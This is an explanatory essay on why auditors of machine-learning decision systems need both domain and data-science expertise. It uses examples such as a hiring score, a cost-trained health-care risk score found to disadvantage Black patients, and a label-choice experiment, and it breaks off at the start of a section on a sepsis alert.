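# Dual expertise in the oversight of machine-learning decision systems: why evaluators need both domain knowledge and data science

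## What a learned proxy is and why judging it takes two kinds of knowledge

A learned proxy is the output of a machine-learning system that an organisation uses in place of something it cannot measure directly. A lender cannot measure whether an applicant will repay, and a hospital cannot measure how ill a patient will be next month, so each buys or builds software that fits a formula to past cases and turns every new case into a score, a class or a recommendation. Proxies are older than machine learning. Cofone and Strandburg (2019) point out in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that employers regularly judge strangers by their education, their years of experience and the impression they make in an interview. With machine learning, the people who make the proxy know how to fit formulas to data but may know little about lending or medicine.

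Such a decision involves four parties. The decision-maker is the organisation that acts on the output, such as a bank or a police force. The developer builds the system and may work for the decision-maker or for a vendor. The decision subject is the person whose loan, treatment or liberty is at stake. The overseer is an auditor, regulator or court that assesses the proxy on behalf of others. To judge whether a proxy is good enough for its use, an overseer needs both domain knowledge and data science. Domain knowledge is knowledge of the field in which the decisions are made. Data science here means knowledge of how people make data, labels, models and tests, and of how these fail. Few people have both. Dual expertise is the combination of the two, in one evaluator or across a team.

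### Five choices behind a hiring score

A hypothetical call-centre company receives 8,000 applications a year and has time for 1,000 interviews. It wants to interview the applicants who would do the job well. Nobody can know who they are before they have done the job, so the company asks a developer for a score for each applicant.

The developer first needs a label, also called the target variable, which is the recorded outcome that the model will predict. Payroll offers a convenient one because it shows whether each person the company ever hired was still employed after twelve months. A recruiter would object that staying is a poor measure of doing the job well, since people leave call centres because the night bus stopped running, and some of the best leave because a competitor pays more. A data scientist would add a problem the recruiter may not have considered, which is that payroll holds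 no outcomes for rejected applicants, so the model will be based on a group that earlier recruiters had already filtered. Suppose supervisors have also graded recorded calls for 600 employees. Those grades are a closer measure of doing the job well, but 600 employees may be too few to fit a reliable model. Choosing between the two labels takes both kinds of knowledge, because the developer must weigh how well each label reflects job performance against how precisely a model can be fitted to it.

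Cofone and Strandburg describe the same trade-off in parole. A parole board wants to know whether a prisoner would commit a violent crime after release. The available records show rearrests, which miss offenders the police never catch and include some people who committed no offence. Rearrests for violent offences are a closer measure, but they are rare and a model needs many examples, so a designer who predicts them instead of all rearrests gives up some accuracy.

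Evaluating the input data also takes both kinds of knowledge. In the parole example, a field called "good behaviour in prison" might count rule infractions or record a guard's opinion, and jobs that a prisoner held informally may never reach the government database. Someone who knows prisons has to say what the field means. A data scientist can find out how many entries are missing and whether they are missing more often for one group than another. Other questions need both experts. A data scientist can show that an applicant's postcode carries information about ethnicity, but someone who knows hiring and employment law has to say whether the call centre may use it anyway.

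The choice of model, meaning the type of formula and the procedure that fits it, comes closest to pure data science. The standard danger is overfitting, in which a formula fits the quirks of past cases so closely that it fails on new ones. Domain knowledge also plays a part, because some formulas are simple enough for a recruiter to read while others are too complex for anyone to read.

Then the company has to pick a threshold, the score above which it invites an applicant. A low threshold brings more false positives, here unsuitable applicants whom the score flags for interview, and a high one brings more false negatives, suitable applicants whom the score misses. The data scientist can tabulate both for every possible threshold. Which mistake is worse is a question about call centres and about fairness to applicants, and no table of errors answers it. (In this example the 1,000 interview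 slots largely settle the matter. In a hospital or a bail court they would not.)

Finally, developers test the model, usually by holding back some of the past cases, running the model on them and counting the errors. External validation is a stricter test that uses data from another place or time, and preferably someone other than the developer runs it. Both tests compare the score with the label. If the label is a poor measure of what the model is meant to predict, even a perfect result shows only that the score reproduces the label, and the problem won't be visible in the figures. A recruiter who cannot read the figures and a data scientist who has never worked in hiring can both approve such a test in good faith.

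A medical case shows what it takes to catch such a fault. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, describes a study in which researchers trained a deep-learning model, a formula too complicated for anyone to read, to sort pneumonia patients by risk. It performed very well on validation tests. The team had also fitted a less accurate model that people could read, which treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Doctors know that asthma raises the risk. Hospitals had therefore routinely treated asthmatics with pneumonia in intensive care, where they did well, and the model had learned from those good outcomes.

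Neither medical knowledge nor data science alone exposes the fault. A doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous does not necessarily know what the formula contains, and a data scientist who sees asthma go with survival sees what looks like a sound pattern. Strandburg adds that the project's medical experts and data scientists could in principle have foreseen the problem, but did not. They found it only when they had a model that both groups could read. A mixed team was therefore not enough by itself. The researchers also noted that the unreadable model might have contained other dangerous patterns that the readable one did not show.

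### From the public to the developer

A principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting an agent (a person or an organisation) to act in the interest of the principal who delegated work to it. Strandburg takes her definition from the management scholar Kathleen Eisenhardt, who says the problem arises when the two have different goals and the principal cannot determine whether the agent behaved appropriately. Both conditions must hold, because a principal has no need to police an agent who shares its goals and can simply check any work it can observe.

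*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises Jensen and Meckling's 1976 account, which divides the cost of a principal-agent relationship into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, and the residual loss from decisions that still diverge from the principal's wishes. Economists also distinguish hidden characteristics, which a principal cannot see before it signs, from hidden actions, which it cannot see afterwards. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) applies these terms to organisations that adopt a ready-made language model. Such an organisation can screen the model by investigating it for itself, or it can rely on signals, which are information that the other side volunteers. Either way, it has to understand the information it gets.

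With learned proxies the delegation runs through several hands.

| Who relies on whom | What the first party wants | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The public on the overseer | Honest and competent checking | How hard the overseer looked, and which questions nobody on its staff knew to ask |
| The overseer on the decision-maker | A true account of how the proxy works in use | How staff act on the score, and what the decision-maker never asked its developer |
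| The decision-maker on the developer | A proxy that tracks the criterion it cares about | Why the developer chose this label, which records it dropped, which tests it ran and did not report |

An overseer that relies on the decision-maker for information will not find out what the decision-maker does not know. If the call-centre company never learned that the label was "still employed after twelve months", an auditor who interviews only the company will not learn it either.

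*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) starts from the premise that decision-makers belong in this chain as agents of the public. This idea is familiar for government bodies. Cofone and Strandburg extend it to private employers, landlords, schools and lenders, on the ground that anti-discrimination and consumer-protection law gives them public duties, while outsiders see only their decisions and not the compromises behind them. They concede that the proper extent of those duties is contentious.

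They expect two kinds of slack. One is shirking, where a designer or buyer puts little effort into decision quality when outsiders cannot tell how much better it could have been. The other is misdirected effort. A court system that fears headlines about released defendants who reoffend may work hard to avoid that error and neglect a less visible one, jailing people unnecessarily. They argue that automation removes neither temptation and shifts the discretion to whoever designs or procures the system. Their example is Amazon, which built a CV-screening model partly to get away from biased hiring but trained it on its own past hiring, so that a biased design decision replaced many biased individual ones.

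### The extra layer

Most of the 2026 article is about secrecy. Decision-makers resist disclosing how their systems work by saying that applicants would game them or competitors would copy them, and Cofone and Strandburg ask when the law should require disclosure anyway. Part of their answer is to let a suspicious error profile trigger further disclosure. A proxy's error profile is the distribution of its errors between the two types and across groups of people. Near the end, they discuss who should receive the information.

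They consider disclosure to the general public the gold standard. But publishing detailed material reveals it to competitors and to people who want to game the system, and most people can't use a page of redacted code. So they consider three narrower audiences: independent auditors, expert government agencies, and the parties or judge in a lawsuit, where a protective order keeps the material confidential. Unions or public-interest groups could play a similar role outside court.

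Each of these intermediaries is also an agent that can fail the public. An auditor may be lenient with whoever pays the fee. A representative may drift from the interests of the people represented, and Cofone and Strandburg suggest a legal duty of loyalty to address this. They regard such problems as serious, well studied and mostly not new.

They make one exception, which is that evaluating a machine-learning system may take expertise in both the field where the proxy operates and the data science behind it. This division of expertise often adds another layer of potential principal-agent problems, between decision-makers and the developers of the proxy. It also complicates the choice of intermediary, since agencies, auditors and representatives "may need dual expertise" and may need information that the decision-makers themselves do not have. Publishing everything would not solve this, because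 someone among the public would still have to combine the two kinds of knowledge. Whether anyone can depends largely on the resources of the people with the most at stake, presumably the decision subjects.

In their introduction, Cofone and Strandburg count both developers and deployers as "decision-makers", and much of their analysis treats the two as a single agent facing the public. This usage can hide the dual-expertise argument from readers, because the new layer lies between developer and deployer. The dual-expertise passage therefore has to separate them, and its claim can be stated only if "decision-maker" means the organisation that uses the proxy.

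The dual-expertise claim is best read as a plausible hypothesis that Cofone and Strandburg have not yet tested. They make it in a single paragraph, hedged with "may" and "often", and work through no case. A footnote cites their 2019 article, which adds two useful points. First, they distinguish three layers of approximation in any learned proxy, which different people control. The decision-maker chooses the data sources, which determines how well the input data reflect the person. The designer makes the choices that determine how well the formula predicts the label. The designer also chooses the label, which determines how well the whole exercise reflects what the decision-maker wanted. The choice that most requires domain knowledge therefore tends to fall to the party with the least of it. Second, they note in a footnote that specialised vendors often keep their tools secret and may thereby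 escape accountability to the organisations that rely on them as well as to decision subjects, but they then set this complication aside.

It also treats two different problems as one, though they need different remedies. If a vendor knows that its label is poor and says nothing to save money, the buyer has a principal-agent problem, and penalties or inspections may help. If the vendor does not know, because nobody there has ever worked in the field, the problem is a coordination failure, which fines will not fix because both parties already want the same thing.

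Strandburg had kept the two apart in 2019. She describes large decision systems as the work of three groups: agenda setters, who fix the goals; rulemakers, who turn the goals into criteria; and adjudicators, who apply the criteria to cases. In the call centre these would be the board, the personnel department and the recruiters. The groups have to explain things to one another so that each can hold the next to account and their work fits together. Using a learned proxy brings data scientists into the rulemaking group. Strandburg says they differ from ordinary rulemakers in three ways: they specialise in tools rather than a subject, they often work for somebody else, and trade-secrecy claims and confidentiality agreements can limit what they may tell the other rulemakers.

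Strandburg compares data scientists to empirical economists rather than to an IT department. Economists can apply their methods in any field, but a good model requires knowledge of its subject, and somebody has to re-examine its assumptions before using it in a new setting. She argues that the manuals and training sessions software firms give their clients work well enough for users but are unlikely to support two professions that are writing decision criteria together.

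Her account is conceptual and doesn't measure how often these barriers do damage. It does rebut the excuse that machine-learning systems can't be explained, because only the formula's route from inputs to output defies explanation. Developers can say in plain words which criteria they automated, which label and inputs they chose, where the training data came from, how they tested the model, and how staff should combine the score with their other knowledge. When a buyer lacks this information, the usual reason is a contract or a failure to ask. She suggests that large agencies employ a data scientist to work between their own experts and the contractors. She also suggests, tentatively, that small agencies in the same field pool their money to share data scientists, who would gradually learn the subject.

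### A worked example

A hypothetical example illustrates how much can depend on whether two reviewers talk to each other. Suppose a developer can use a convenient label or spend 200,000 more on a better one, and pays 1,000,000 if an overseer catches it using the convenient one. If the developer is risk-neutral, meaning it weighs only expected money, it will use the convenient label whenever the chance of detection is below 20%, because the expected penalty is then less than the 200,000 it saves.

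Like the asthma problem, the flaw shows only when someone considers a domain fact and a data fact together. The overseer has one reviewer for each kind of fact. Each reviewer independently finds the relevant fact with probability 0.6, so they find both with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. They then have to pool what they found.

- If they pool their findings with probability 0.3, detection is 0.36 × 0.3 = 0.108. The expected penalty is 108,000, and the developer gains 92,000 on average by cutting the corner.
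- If they pool with probability 0.8, detection is 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.288. The expected penalty is 288,000, and the shortcut loses 88,000.

The developer stops taking the shortcut once pooling passes about 0.56, although neither reviewer has become any better at the job. Improving one reviewer helps less. If pooling stays at 0.3 and the data reviewer becomes infallible, detection rises only to 0.18, and the shortcut is still profitable. By contrast, if either reviewer could spot the flaw alone, two reviewers who each had a 0.6 chance of doing so would find it with probability 0.84, without needing to talk. A second reviewer adds another chance to catch that kind of flaw, whereas a flaw that takes both facts to see is missed if either reviewer fails.

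The assumption of independence matters somewhat. If both reviewers succeed on exactly the same files, they find both facts with probability 0.6, and pooling at 0.3 gives 0.18. If their successes overlap as little as possible, the joint probability falls to 0.2, and even pooling at 0.8 gives only 0.16. Access also affects the result. If the data fact is in the vendor's files and pooling is at 0.8, the overseer must obtain those files in about 70% of cases before the threat deters anyone. A legislature could instead raise the penalty, to above 1.85 million in the worse case. The example leaves out reputation, professional pride and the chance that a journalist finds the flaw first, all of which favour the honest choice. It also assumes that the developer knows the label is poor.

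Some audit practice already aims at the pooling step. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a scoping review of AI audits, cites a 2020 work that calls for a radiologist and a data scientist to sit together for hours and read every case the system got wrong. That puts pooling close to 1, but it takes a lot of both experts' time. Domain experts were involved in 44.8% of the documents in the review, typically when an audit needed someone to set its expectations or interpret subjective results. The figure counts involvement, which is a weaker standard than having two people read the same failures.

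Other proposals change different terms of the multiplication. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns audits of the leading AI companies, advises auditors who lack a skill to subcontract, with a lead auditor who coordinates the work and is accountable for all of it. Subcontracting raises the chance that somebody finds each fact, and the lead auditor is responsible for bringing the facts together. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) requires an audit without the necessary expertise to state how the gap limits its conclusions. This helps readers judge how far to trust a report that found no flaws, though it doesn't help the audit find more.

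### What an evaluated party prefers to reveal

In the worked example, the overseer at least knows what kind of fact to look for. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) studies an evaluator that does not. This evaluator can collect and verify any measurement it has heard of, but it is unaware of some relevant measurements that the agent under evaluation knows about. The question is when the agent would volunteer one.

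Their model is a game about pay. A principal values a finished task at an amount *b*. The agent's cost varies from task to task, and the principal knows only how costs are distributed. The principal offers a price *p*, and the agent does the task if its cost is below *p*. The principal picks the price that maximises *F*(*p*)(*b* − *p*), where *F*(*p*) is the probability that the agent does the task. Before the principal makes an offer, the agent can reveal that some variable connected with cost exists, which lets the principal set a different price for each value of the variable. The agent must decide whether to reveal the variable before it knows what the values will be, and it cannot lie about them.

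Two theorems cover variables that split tasks at a cost threshold. The agent gains by revealing a variable that singles out the most expensive tasks, if the distribution of costs meets certain regularity conditions and the task is worth somewhat more than the highest possible cost. Under similar conditions, the agent loses by revealing a variable that singles out the cheapest tasks.

A numerical example that meets the conditions shows why. Costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the task is worth 150 to the principal. With no other information, the principal offers 75, and the agent gains 28.1 on average. If the agent reveals a flag for tasks that cost more than 90, the principal offers 100 for flagged tasks and still offers 75 for the rest. The agent's average gain rises slightly, to 28.6, because the agent now profits from some high-cost tasks. If the flag instead marks tasks that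 cost less than 10, the principal offers 10 for those and 80 for the others, and the agent's average gain falls to 25. The principal's average gain rises from 56.3 with no flag to 61.3 with the first flag and 63 with the second. Wang and colleagues prove that the principal always benefits when the agent reveals information. Their example is a university that tells a government funder how many low-income students it enrols, which signals high costs, but does not disclose the private donations it expects.

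The agent can also add random noise to the variable before revealing it. In some cases it prefers this to either hiding the variable or revealing it exactly, and both sides gain if it would otherwise have hidden it. Cofone and Strandburg reach a similar conclusion through legal argument, recommending less detailed disclosure as an alternative to a standoff over secrets. The paper that presents the model also applies it to a week of Uber and Lyft prices from Boston in 2018. The results are consistent with the theory, but the scenarios are hypothetical, and no driver in the data chose what to reveal.

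The theorems concern cost and pay, so they do not show that a vendor of a learned proxy will hide a bad label, though they give a reason to expect that what it volunteers will make its task look hard. The premise carries over better than the theorems, because even an overseer with full legal power to demand documents cannot demand a breakdown that it does not know anyone could compute. A hospital inspector without data science may not think to ask for error rates by year of admission, and a data scientist without clinical experience may not think to ask about asthma. The model also favours the evaluator by assuming that the principal can verify a measurement once it is revealed, whereas a vendor with a confidentiality clause can admit that a test exists and still refuse to hand over the results. Most models of evaluation assume that the principal already knows what to measure, as *Operationalizing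 Counterfactual Metrics* (2023) does when it studies how an organisation should reward health-care providers on quality metrics.

### Have courts and agencies not always relied on experts?

Courts and agencies already handle technical evidence that they lack the training to produce, and this objection is stronger than enthusiasts for new oversight bodies tend to allow. Judges without medical training hear medical evidence, and agencies base safety rules on statistics that their lawyers could not have produced. Strandburg herself provides much of the support for the objection. She says a summary of the training data and test results would serve much the same purpose in an agency's file as the technical studies that agencies already put there for courts to review. Advocacy groups can learn too, as breast-cancer patient advocates did when they found sympathetic scientists to teach them the technicalities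 of their cause. Her comparison with economists also supports the objection, since government has long used specialists whose models go wrong without knowledge of the subject.

So the need for two kinds of knowledge is not new, but Strandburg points to a difference in what the specialist's work does. An economist's model usually informs a rule that somebody then writes out in words, and people who know the field can read that rule and think of cases in which it would go wrong. The data scientist's model assesses the cases directly. If that model is unreadable, nobody can check it this way, and the validation figures are no substitute because they cover only the cases in the data, not unusual ones that arise later.

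Tools that explain a model's behavior can partly help. Strandburg describes a model that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background of the photographs. Once researchers produced an approximate explanation of how the model worked, nearly all observers could see that snow played a key role. But everybody knows enough about wolves to see that snow is the wrong clue, whereas interpreting the asthma pattern took a doctor's knowledge. This suggests that explanation tools help most in fields where domain knowledge is common, and overseers seldom need to call an expert in those fields.

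The stronger reason to call learned proxies new is that the organisation using one may not have the information needed to judge it. When a court lacks knowledge, it ordinarily makes the parties produce what they know and lets their experts argue over it. This works when the party whose decision is under challenge holds the relevant facts. A hospital or police force that bought its proxy from outside may never have learned what the label was, and its contract may bar it from finding out. Buyers of complicated machinery have been in that position before, so even this is a difference of degree, but it is a large one when the machinery is used to decide who gets an interview or goes to jail. If an overseer orders the call-centre company to explain its score, the company may truthfully reply that nobody there knows. The overseer then has to send an order to the vendor, and somebody has to know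 what to ask for in it.

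## A health-care score trained on cost

Many American hospitals run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software that scores every patient and picks out those with the highest scores. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used scores in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

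The study covered insured primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. A score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme. Above the 55th percentile, the patient's doctor received background data and a prompt to consider enrolment. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared laboratory results and blood-pressure readings, which depend less on how doctors record diagnoses. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

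To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a selection without the gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, and stopped when the next two candidates for a swap were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The abstract describes this as the share of patients "receiving additional help", but the simulation covers only automatic selection, and doctors had a say in who enrolled. It also swaps patients according to the conditions they turned out to have, which can't be known when the score is calculated. The 46.5% therefore shows how far the score was from an ideal selection, and a better model might not reach that figure.

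### Three checks the score would have passed

The developer built the model on insurance claims. The inputs, which excluded race, were a year of data on age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Obermeyer (2024) explained in his written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that developers used spending because health datasets include it but have no variable called "future health needs".

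Hospitals wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme, which would require estimating its effect on each person. Instead, they substituted need for benefit, assuming that the neediest patients would benefit most. The developer then substituted spending for need, assuming that the neediest patients would cost most.

An overseer who knew nothing about American health care could have run several sensible checks on the result.

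| Check | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use race as an input? | No | Pass |
| Does the programme under-represent Black patients? | They made up 11.9% of the sample and 19.2% of those enrolled | Pass |
| Do Black and White patients with the same score cost about the same? | $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score; $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5% | Pass |
| Are Black and White patients with the same score equally ill? | 4.8 and 3.8 chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | Fail |

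The last two rows both test calibration. A score *R* is calibrated across groups for an outcome *Y* if E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White], meaning that people with the same score have the same average outcome regardless of group. *Y* is cost in the first of these rows and illness in the second. A data scientist can run both tests, but developers normally test a model against its label, which here was cost. Illness became the obvious outcome to test only after somebody asked what the programme was for.

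An overseer who suspected that unequal access to care distorts spending could still have been misled by a first look at the data. Black patients in the sample cost more on average than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. They cost less, by $1,801 a year, only when compared with white patients who had the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including distance from care, the demands of jobs and children, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which a clinician might recognise as a sign that care came late.

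A simplified example shows why a more accurate model would not have helped. Suppose each chronic condition adds $3,000 a year to a White patient's spending, and a Black patient with the same conditions spends $1,800 less. If each has four conditions, the White patient costs $12,000 and the Black patient costs $10,200, so a model that predicts cost perfectly ranks the White patient higher. The Black patient would need 4.6 conditions to get the same score. More data would make the model produce this ranking more reliably.

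### Two facts that were already public

In 2016 the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used scores, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. In terms of the earlier worked example, people had found both facts years before but had not pooled them.

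Clinicians who used the score were badly placed to notice its flaw, because they see one patient at a time and the flaw shows up in a comparison across thousands. According to Obermeyer, many developers describe their cost predictors as predicting "health risks" or "health needs", and a doctor who sees a risk score has little reason to think of spending. Doctors did have the patient's records and might have corrected the ranking case by case, but the study found little evidence that they did. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, at the rate it actually enrolled from that band, 18.3% of those enrolled would have been Black. The actual figure was 19.2%, a difference that may be due to chance (reported P = 0.83). Picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%.

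The team that found it combined both kinds of knowledge. Obermeyer is an emergency physician and a professor of public health at Berkeley. Sendhil Mullainathan, who designed and ran the analysis with him, was at the University of Chicago's business school. Brian Powers worked in a Boston hospital's department of medicine and Christine Vogeli at a health-policy centre. In the acknowledgements, they thank two more people for data science expertise.

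They also had unusual access. Researchers usually study commercial software from the outside, so they can document a disparity but have to guess at its cause. This team had the scores, the inputs, the label and the patients' later health records. They got the data through their work with the hospital and had no contact with the developer until they had finished. No confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish.

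Cofone and Strandburg expect an overseer to need information that the decision-maker does not have, but here the hospital's cooperation was apparently enough. A hospital with a similar dataset and a curious analyst could have made the same comparison. The case is stronger evidence that evaluation takes two kinds of knowledge than that developers keep the necessary facts from their customers.

### What changes with another label

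Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, leaving out race and changing only the label. The first model predicted total cost. The second predicted avoidable cost, meaning cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The researchers tested each model on a held-out third of the data and looked at the patients it ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

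| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models does best on its own label and none does badly on the others, so a data scientist who compared them on accuracy could defend any of them. Yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

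Choosing among them requires knowing what care-management programmes do. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the programmes raise spending on primary care and home help. They work mainly by preventing sudden crises that put patients in hospital. A hospital that cares only about money should therefore prefer to predict avoidable costs, and the model trained on chronic conditions captures almost as much of those as the model trained on total cost (18.2% against 18.7%). The case for training on total cost looks weak even on financial grounds.

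Someone with clinical knowledge alone could not have settled the question either. A doctor might well say that the score should predict illness, but would not know whether the claims data could support such a model or how much accuracy the hospital would lose. Health also has no single measure. A count of conditions does not distinguish mild from severe disease, and it may miss undiagnosed conditions in patients who rarely see a doctor. The researchers conclude that producing better labels takes a deep understanding of the field, the skill to extract the right data, and repeated experiments.

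### What the developer and the regulators did

When the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated their analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Together, the researchers and the developer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers continued to work with the company without pay, hoping to put a better label into a later version.

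The Science article did not name the company, but New York's regulators did. On 25 October 2019, the date of the journal issue, the state's financial-services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth Group about Impact Pro, a product of its subsidiary Optum. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) quotes their demand that the company show the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The reply was true but did not answer the regulators' question about health.

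The letter suggests that the regulators understood only part of the problem. They blamed the product for "relying on historic spending" to assess current patients. Past spending was among the inputs, but a developer could remove it and the model could still predict future spending from diagnoses and prescriptions. An order based on a literal reading of the letter could have changed the inputs without changing the label, which was future spending. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports that the two departments said they were opening an investigation and called the results unlawful in New York. The outcome of the investigation is unclear.

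Federal bodies mostly listened and asked questions. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to large insurers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, invited Obermeyer to its research conference twice, to speak on the study (*PrivacyCon 2020 Agenda*, 2020) and on his guide to finding bias in algorithms (*PrivacyCon 2021 Agenda*, 2021). At a February 2024 hearing, published as the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), Wyden asked how such a flawed system came into general use and answered that nobody was watching. He added that the federal health department still did not really oversee such systems. A bill that he and Booker had introduced would require health systems, as the decision-makers, to check regularly whether their AI tools cause harmful bias.

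Obermeyer's written testimony for that hearing says that many of the biased algorithms his team studied "remain in use today", referring to cost-based scores in general. When asked about Impact Pro itself, he testified that it was unclear whether anyone still marketed it, according to KFF Health News' *The Health 202*. This evidence is not enough to say with confidence whether Impact Pro still uses the cost label in 2026, let alone whether its competitors do.

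The evidence points more towards a coordination failure than a principal-agent problem. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had built similar cost-based scores even though they had no product to sell, and the developer confirmed the flaw when outsiders demonstrated it. But the hospital's contracts made it bear part of the cost of its patients' care, so it had its own reason to accept a score that identified expensive people. Any conflict of interest may have been more between the hospital and the public than between the hospital and the developer.

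Obermeyer draws a lesson that would reduce the need for dual expertise. He told the Senate that buyers and regulators need not understand a model's inputs or its inner workings. They should make developers state exactly what the model predicts, then test those predictions on independent data, overall and for protected groups. This avoids fights over trade secrets, and honest naming would have given every hospital one of the two facts it needed. (He also disclosed that a company he co-founded offers such tests, as a free service with charitable funding.)

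Under the proposal, if Optum had sold its product as a cost predictor, it would have passed a test of whether it predicted cost accurately for both groups. Someone at the hospital would still have had to know that cost is a poor measure of need when patients have unequal access to care. Regulators could also require tests against illness, but then they would have to decide how to measure illness.

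### An experiment in choosing labels

*Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) formalises the limits of testing against a label. Nobody has recorded *Y*\*, what the organisation cares about, so someone constructs a label *Y* = *g*(*U*) from the outcomes *U* that the dataset does contain. A model *f* then predicts *Y* from the inputs *X*. Evaluators can use the data to test *f* but not *g*, because testing *g* would require *Y*\*. In the hospital case, *g* selected the next year's spending as the label.

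Their 2025 preprint describes two more cases. A car-finance firm wanted to predict whether dealers would approve a borrower but lacked many of the dealers' decisions, so it predicted credit scores instead. It had data on those, and an analyst knew that they mattered in approvals. A child-welfare tool predicted foster-care placement and repeat referrals. After it was built, caseworkers objected that these outcomes reflect long-term maltreatment, while their priority is to spot immediate danger.

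The 2026 paper reports an experiment on how people make such choices when software lets them try labels quickly. The 48 participants were science and technology students with some training in machine learning, and 33 had applied it to a real problem. Each played a data scientist in a university's student-affairs office during the COVID-19 pandemic. One task was to find students who needed therapy, and the other was to find students who needed tutoring. Participants could use any of ten yes-or-no survey answers as the label, or join two with "or", which gave them 55 options. For the therapy task, the answers ranged from frequent worry about mental health to frequent hand-washing and online grocery shopping.

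The software trained a model for any label the participant chose and showed its sensitivity, the share of students with that label whom the model catches. Guo and colleagues had arranged the options so that the more relevant labels were harder to predict. They compared four versions of the software:

- The baseline made no recommendations.
- The performance-first version ranked labels by sensitivity.
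- The relevance-first version ranked them by relevance, which a language model estimated by comparing the wording of the label with the wording of the goal.
- The Pareto version showed both scores and put at the top the labels that no other label beat on both.

Each participant used two versions, so 24 people used each one.

People who saw a relevance score chose much more relevant labels. Compared with the baseline, the difference was 1.14 standard deviations for the relevance-first version and 1.16 for the Pareto version. Compared with the performance-first version, it was 1.33 and 1.34. They gave up some sensitivity, with models from the Pareto version scoring 0.84 standard deviations below the baseline and 1.13 below the performance-first version. Records of what people tried show that baseline users began with relevant labels and drifted towards ones that were easier to predict, which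 Guo and colleagues call performance bias. They did not seem to notice, since users of all four versions rated their final choice "moderately relevant" on average, and their confidence did not differ significantly.

The main analysis graded relevance with a language-model score that two of the groups could see on screen, which favours those groups. Guo and colleagues also graded the choices using the participants' own judgements of which labels were more relevant. By that measure, the Pareto version still had an advantage over the performance-first version, but the advantage shrank to about 0.8 standard deviations. Its advantage over the baseline fell to 0.75 and missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.066). The evidence that ranking by performance misleads people is therefore stronger than the evidence that they choose badly without any recommendations. The experiment also doesn't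 measure how often relevance and accuracy conflict in practice, because the researchers designed the task to make them conflict.

The choice of participants limits the study but also makes it useful for the question of dual expertise. They were students who knew enough data science to read the results and something about student life. Even with this modest knowledge of both fields, many settled for a less relevant label when sensitivity was the only number they saw. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that experienced professionals may be less prone to this. Still, a team that includes a domain expert may make the same mistake if its meetings focus on a table of accuracy figures.

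A relevance score like Guo and colleagues' would probably not have prevented the hospital's mistake, because it compares wording, and "health-care costs" is worded much like "health-care needs". They concede that such scores can miss causal relationships and context that an expert would see. Cost was a bad label because of who gets treated in America, which the variable's name does not reveal.

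## A sepsis alert bought by hospitals

A score can also fail because its prediction comes too late. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But sepsis is hard to recognise early. Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher at the University of Michigan, says in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain of sepsis afterwards but often not while it is happening. A warning therefore helps only if it arrives before the staff have recognised the sepsis.

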